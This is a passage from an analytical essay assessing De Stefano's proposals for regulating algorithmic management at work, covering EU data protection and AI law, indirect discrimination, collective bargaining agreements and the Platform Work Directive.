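In December 2024, the CJEU ruled in case C-65/23 that collective agreements under Article 88 of the GDPR must also comply with the regulation's general requirements, and that courts can fully review whether they do. This suits De Stefano's purpose because unions can negotiate additional protection, but a weak works council can't make unlawful monitoring lawful by agreeing to it.

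The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds some specific rules that did not exist when De Stefano wrote. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would probably rule out many uses of voice analysis. The Act also classifies many systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring as high-risk. Employers that use these systems must arrange human oversight and inform workers in advance. Someone affected by a significant decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation even if a person made the final choice, which makes this right broader than the GDPR's.

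These duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out in their November 2026 article, the Act also doesn't cover management tools that don't meet its definition of AI. A simple program that counts keystrokes and sends a warning when the count drops below a fixed number could be just as oppressive as a high-risk system and still fall outside the Act entirely.

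### Discrimination behind an "aura" of objectivity

De Stefano doubts that software is unbiased. Programmers may build in their own idea of a good worker and penalise people with disabilities who don't match it. Software that learns from a company's past hiring can repeat old discrimination under what he calls an "aura" of objectivity, which may make applicants less likely to question it.

Hiding sex or race from the software is not enough to prevent discrimination. De Stefano explains that a program can rely on *proxies*, using career breaks to identify women, or postcodes and names to identify members of minorities. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company whose software has no data on their sex but rejects everyone who has had a career break. If more of the women have had one, the software will reject more women than men.

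| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected for a career break | 5 | 40 |
| Passed | 95 | 60 |
| Pass rate | 95% | 60% |

Women pass at 0.63 times the rate of men (60 divided by 95). Since 1978, American agencies have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, as a rule of thumb. EU law has no fixed threshold, but this gap would be hard to dismiss as chance.

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex, as the software would if it rejected applicants because they were women. In the example it also rejects men with career breaks, so the more natural claim is *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. If the employer said that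 the job requires up-to-date skills, it would have to explain why it didn't use a skills test.

Discrimination law therefore provides the kind of enforceable standard that De Stefano says the right to contest a decision lacks. If a rejected woman learns that she would have passed without her career break, she has part of a case. She would still need the pass rates for men and women, which she can't get from an explanation of her own result.

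De Stefano writes much more fully about the problem of discrimination than about legal measures against it. He calls for transparent criteria and for regulation that prevents discriminatory outcomes, but he doesn't discuss indirect discrimination, the burden of proof or statistical audits. None of the chapter's 86 notes cites an EU equality directive or a discrimination judgment.

In December 2020, in a case brought by trade unions, a court in Bologna applied existing anti-discrimination law to a system that Deliveroo had used to rank its Italian riders. Riders with better scores could book shifts earlier. A rider who cancelled late lost points whether she was ill, was on strike or had changed her mind. Because the system ignored the reason, it could penalise union activity without any data on who supported a union. The court found indirect discrimination because the rule put riders who joined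 a strike at a particular disadvantage.

In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant is the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither order found that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it does. But if the agency theory succeeds, one case against a supplier could affect hiring at thousands of companies. De Stefano's 2020 proposals focus on the people and organisations that use the software, but he and Aloisi now argue that suppliers must be accountable too.

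### What privacy law leaves out

Aloisi and De Stefano also stress that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. They say privacy protection was not designed to protect workers' rights or give workers collective oversight of technology. De Stefano had made a similar point in the 2020 essay, calling for rules on how technology directs work as well as on the data it collects.

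A warehouse could announce the target of 300 items an hour in advance, record only each picker's count, explain every warning and have a manager investigate before anyone loses her job, and the pickers could still go home exhausted every night. Discrimination law would help if the target put older or disabled workers at a particular disadvantage, but it doesn't stop an employer from being equally demanding with everyone. Health and safety law may prohibit a pace that injures people, but a safe pace can still be unreasonable. A data protection authority can check whether the warehouse counted the items lawfully, but it has no general power to decide how high the target should be.

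## Why does he put collective bargaining at the centre, and does it work?

De Stefano wants unions and employers to negotiate matters like the picking target, and he calls this "negotiating the algorithm". He argues that an employer's powers affect the whole workforce as well as individuals. A warehouse usually sets one target for everybody, so a picker who complains alone can at best win an exemption for herself, while a union can bargain over the target.

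He also doubts that individuals can cope alone with software this complex. The applicant rejected because of a career break can't work out the pass rates for men and women from her own result, but a union can ask for figures on all applicants.

Legislation also changes slowly, so De Stefano leaves the details to collective agreements. The European Commission, for example, proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and governments had until December 2026 to put it into national law.

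These practical reasons rest on the idea of enabling rights, which De Stefano uses in the 2020 essay to argue that collective bargaining does more than raise wages. A legal right to a rest break does little for a picker who fears that taking one will lower her hourly rate. Her union can get breaks left out of the calculation and complain on her behalf if the software counts them anyway.

Bargaining also partly solves the problem with Barassi's account of consent, in which a worker agrees only once. If an employer has to negotiate each new system with the union, workers can consent again as the employer's powers grow, but only as a group. A union might accept closer monitoring in return for higher pay, and a member who valued her privacy more than the money would still be bound by the deal. This is one reason why De Stefano needs human rights and legislation to set a floor for the agreements.

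Other labour lawyers have adopted the idea. In *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, Collins and Atkinson (2023) use De Stefano's phrase to sum up the argument that workers need a say in how employers deploy these systems.

### What he wants people to negotiate

The 2020 essay contains the following proposals, some for legislation and some for collective agreements:

- limits on the data that employers collect about workers' performance and personal characteristics, and on how they use it;
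- criteria for evaluating work that workers know and their unions can negotiate;
- human review of any disciplinary measure that relies on monitoring data, and of any decision by software to raise the pace of work;
- a human decision whenever the criteria change, even if the software could update them by itself;
- joint or independent bodies that would own and manage some of the data about workers;
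- training for workers, managers, union officials and personnel staff;
- tax incentives for investment in technology, on condition that firms pursue sustainability goals and engage in *social dialogue*, which covers negotiation, consultation and the exchange of information between employers, workers and governments.

The rules on human decisions put the human-in-command principle into practice. In its 2017 opinion, the European Economic and Social Committee also wanted workers to help develop the systems they would use, so that they kept enough autonomy and satisfaction in their jobs. De Stefano adds a liability rule that makes a manager who follows the software's suggestion, and her organisation, accountable for the result.

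His rule on changing criteria is harder to apply. Suppose a delivery app detects that riders who accept orders quickly also deliver quickly, and starts to reward quick acceptance. Under De Stefano's rule, a manager would have to approve the new criterion, tell the riders about it and be ready to negotiate. But a program that recalculates its weights every night changes its criteria slightly each time, which is too often to negotiate every change. A workable agreement would probably fix which factors the software may use and limit how much each can count. De Stefano doesn't say how large a change must be for his rule to apply.

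He says even less about the bodies that would hold workers' data. These bodies could give a union its own evidence about pay or the pace of work, but he doesn't explain who would fund them or what an employer could still do with the data.

### Laws that already govern technological change

De Stefano cites the law on collective dismissals as proof that governments can regulate the effects of technology. Employers planning such dismissals commonly have to involve a public authority and consult workers' representatives. Consultation can also start much earlier. EU Directive 2002/14 requires employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in the organisation of work. A warehouse that plans to replace paper picking lists with scanners that direct each worker would normally have to raise the plan with the representatives before installing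 the scanners. The directive exempts small firms, since each country can limit it to undertakings with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20. In Sweden, employers must also keep unions regularly informed about production, finances and personnel policy.

De Stefano admits that collective dismissal law softens the consequences of job losses but can't prevent them, especially if new machines displace many people quickly. These laws refute the claim that regulation is impossible, but they are weaker evidence that regulation gives workers much influence, because an employer can listen to every objection and then go ahead with the dismissals.

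Two of the studies behind his economic claim report associations, which don't prove causation. Zoe Adams, Simon Deakin and colleagues scored the laws on dismissal and non-standard work in 117 countries from 1990 to 2013 and found that stronger protection was associated with slightly higher employment and lower unemployment. Deakin, Malmberg and Sarkar studied unemployment and labour's share of national income in six rich countries from 1970 to 2010. They found no consistent link between protective labour law in general and unemployment, though laws on working time and employee representation were associated with better results.

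FitzRoy and Kraft were better able to isolate cause and effect. In 1976 a German law raised employees' share of supervisory board seats from a third to half in companies with more than 2,000 employees, despite opposition from employers. They compared firms before and after the change and found a small gain in productivity.

A more recent experiment is closer to De Stefano's subject. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD paper, Milanez (2025) took a simulated management system to three German manufacturing firms and varied its design in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and representatives of works councils (bodies that employees elect to represent them within a company) then discussed the design. They agreed on a version that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

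Aloisi and De Stefano's November 2026 article cites this experiment as showing that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". That claim is too strong, because the participants judged a simulation and nobody measured output after months of real use. All three firms were also in Germany, where managers are used to works councils. Milanez herself calls for larger studies in more sectors and countries. The experiment does show that the two sides can compromise when they discuss a specific design, which is more relevant to De Stefano's case than the studies he cited in 2020.

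### What unions and works councils have won

The best collection of real agreements is *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, an ILO working paper by Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025). They conducted 19 interviews and 7 email exchanges, mostly with workers' representatives, and also used documents, news reports and earlier research. Several of the agreements closely match De Stefano's proposals.

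At Deutsche Telekom, managers can see performance figures only for groups of at least five employees. Each employee can look up her own figures, but her team leader isn't allowed to ask for them. A committee of managers and employee representatives assesses the risks of new software and decides whether it requires formal negotiations. IBM Germany's agreement prohibits automated personnel decisions without human oversight. A council that includes employee representatives reviews AI systems' recommendations and corrects them if necessary.

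The Swedish mining company Boliden uses a wifi system to locate its workers. Under local agreements, the system identifies them only by anonymous numbers. The company can find out who they are in an emergency, but only after a union representative enters a password. In Britain, the GMB union got the delivery company Hermes to reprogram its payment system so that couriers would always receive at least the minimum wage.

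Works councillors at Deutsche Telekom and IBM thought that the agreements had improved health and safety and made staff more positive about the AI systems that the companies did adopt, but these councillors had negotiated the agreements themselves. Doellgast and colleagues found their cases through conferences and personal recommendations, which probably favours successes, and they don't claim to be comprehensive. The cases therefore show what bargaining can achieve but not how often it does so.

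They also show how much bargaining depends on the law that supports it. German works councils have a statutory right of *co-determination* over technology that monitors performance or behaviour, so the employer needs their agreement or a ruling from an arbitration board. In Norway, a union complained to the data protection authority about video monitoring in a telecommunications company's call centres. The authority found that the monitoring violated employees' privacy, and negotiations then became more cooperative. Data protection law gave the union leverage in this case, though it may be too weak on its own, as De Stefano argues.

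Even German law doesn't guarantee workers a lasting influence. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2025), in *Between control and participation*, studied a logistics company that introduced software to manage storage, picking and inspection. The works council won agreements that stopped management from using the software to cut jobs or raise targets. But workers had no continuing role in implementing the system, because mainly managers and developers knew how it worked. Management hadn't set out to create a surveillance regime, but Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the result was a "disempowerment of workers".

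This is a serious difficulty for De Stefano, who relies on unions to understand what individual workers can't. Training, which he includes almost as an afterthought, may matter as much as the right to bargain. German law helps works councils hire outside AI experts. At the British delivery firm Parcelforce, union representatives receive the same training as depot managers on the system that tracks how drivers brake and accelerate.

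### Workers without a union

Many of the workers whom algorithms control most closely have nobody to bargain for them. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* explains that American platforms often classify their workers as independent contractors, which denies them the protection of federal collective bargaining law. Even for employees, the law doesn't clearly require employers to bargain over algorithmic management. In Kenya, 150 content moderators voted in 2023 to register a union, but the authorities at first refused to register it because other unions already represented the same kind of worker. The moderators then allied with an established union, but still had no collective agreement when Doellgast and colleagues wrote.

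De Stefano can reply that he also wants a general legislative framework, which would protect people with no union. Bargaining for a whole sector can also protect employees who lack a strong union at their own workplace. A 2021 Spanish banking agreement, for example, gives staff a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables. But where unions are weak and bargaining takes place firm by firm, as in most of the American private sector, legislation has to provide most of the protection that De Stefano expects from bargaining.

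### Consultation that comes too late

An employer can also consult workers in name only. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, 63 per cent of firms claimed to consult workers. The trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) responded in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that firms mainly consulted managers. TUAC, which has an interest in the result, also reports evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions.

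Timing is just as important, because once a firm has bought a system and trained its supervisors, a union can do little more than ask for small changes. Aloisi and De Stefano now argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence, and that bargaining must cover its design as well as its introduction. Britain's Royal Mail accepted something similar in a 2020 agreement, which requires consultation at the concept stage and limits trials of new technology to 90 days.

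### Reviewers who only approve

Human review fails if the reviewer approves whatever the software suggests, as the Amsterdam court found in the case of Uber's dismissals. A manager who has an hour in a shift to deal with 60 warnings can spend one minute on each. She may also fear being blamed if she overrules the software and turns out to be wrong. In the OECD survey, managers' most common concern about these tools was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong.

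De Stefano's liability rule gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them time or information. It could even be unfair to a junior supervisor who has to answer for a score she can't check, so he is right to hold the organisation accountable as well.

Some unions have found a better solution by restricting what reaches the reviewer. At UPS in the United States, the 2023 contract prevents managers from using GPS or vehicle data as the sole basis for discipline, though the human review can still be careless. Parcelforce's agreement is stricter and bars the company from using the technology to discipline drivers at all. At Deutsche Telekom, team leaders see only group averages, so they have no individual scores to approve.

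### Cost and duplication

Employers can object that new rules would add costs and repeat what the GDPR and the AI Act already require. A company that uses AI to rank its staff may already have to explain the same decision under both laws, and a further law with slightly different definitions would add paperwork without necessarily helping anyone. But neither law lets workers negotiate a target, and the AI Act does not cover some simple monitoring tools. The overlap is therefore a good reason to coordinate new rules with existing ones, but not to leave these problems unaddressed.

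Employers' organisations have accepted much of the principle. In 2020 BusinessEurope and other employers' associations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation with the European Trade Union Confederation. The agreement endorses human control of AI and recommends that workers be able to contest AI decisions about personnel matters, but it has no formal mechanism to ensure that companies comply.

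Negotiation may also save employers some trouble. At Deutsche Telekom and IBM, a standard procedure reduced the risk that a works council would oppose an expensive system after the company had paid for it. But there is no good estimate of what De Stefano's full set of proposals would cost, especially for a small firm without a personnel department.

### From proposals to law

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, comes closest to turning De Stefano's proposals into law. It creates a rebuttable presumption of employment: if the facts suggest that a platform controls a courier, the platform has to prove that she isn't its employee. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the directive also gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions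 and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

| De Stefano's proposal in 2020 | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Limits on data collection | Platforms may not process certain data, such as private conversations or emotional states |
| Criteria that workers know | Platforms must explain their automated systems |
| Criteria that unions can negotiate | Platforms must consult workers' representatives but don't need their agreement |
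| Human review of discipline | A person must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the worker can ask for a review |
| Joint bodies to hold workers' data | No equivalent |
| Tax incentives tied to social dialogue | No equivalent |

The directive thus gives workers most of the individual protections De Stefano wanted, but only a right to consultation where he wanted bargaining. All but four EU countries missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 to implement it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), and unions warn that some of the others plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

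A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready and wrote that about half of the remaining countries were debating legislation. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, so the delay affects many workers, but the directive does not help warehouse pickers or bank clerks even where it is in force.

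Beyond the EU, the ILO's annual conference decided in June 2025 that global standards on platform work should be a convention with an accompanying recommendation. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so this route is also slow.

For ordinary jobs in the EU, the main prospect is the planned Quality Jobs Act, which is to include a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission opened a second round of consultation on it in July 2026. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission executive vice-president responsible for the act, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. That would only start the legislative process, since the European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text.

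Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to give workers in every sector the same minimum rights, whether or not the software counts as AI. Workers and their representatives would know which systems an employer uses, what data and criteria shape important decisions, and how the systems affect working conditions. Employers would have to assess the risks to equality, health and safety, autonomy and collective rights before they introduce a system and for as long as they use it. The Act would prohibit intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity. Workers would have a right to independent human review and effective remedies, and employers would have to suspend harmful systems. Employers would remain responsible for software they buy, and its suppliers would be accountable for flaws.

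Transparency, human review and the employer's responsibility were in the 2020 essay. The continuing risk assessments, the duty to suspend a system and the accountability of suppliers are new. So is the demand that human review be independent, which would make it harder for a supervisor simply to approve the software's decision. In 2020 De Stefano described how GPS could reveal that drivers were gathering to organise, but he proposed no specific ban on monitoring union activity. Such a ban would protect the bargaining that his other proposals depend on, because workers who fear their employer is tracking their meetings may never form a union.
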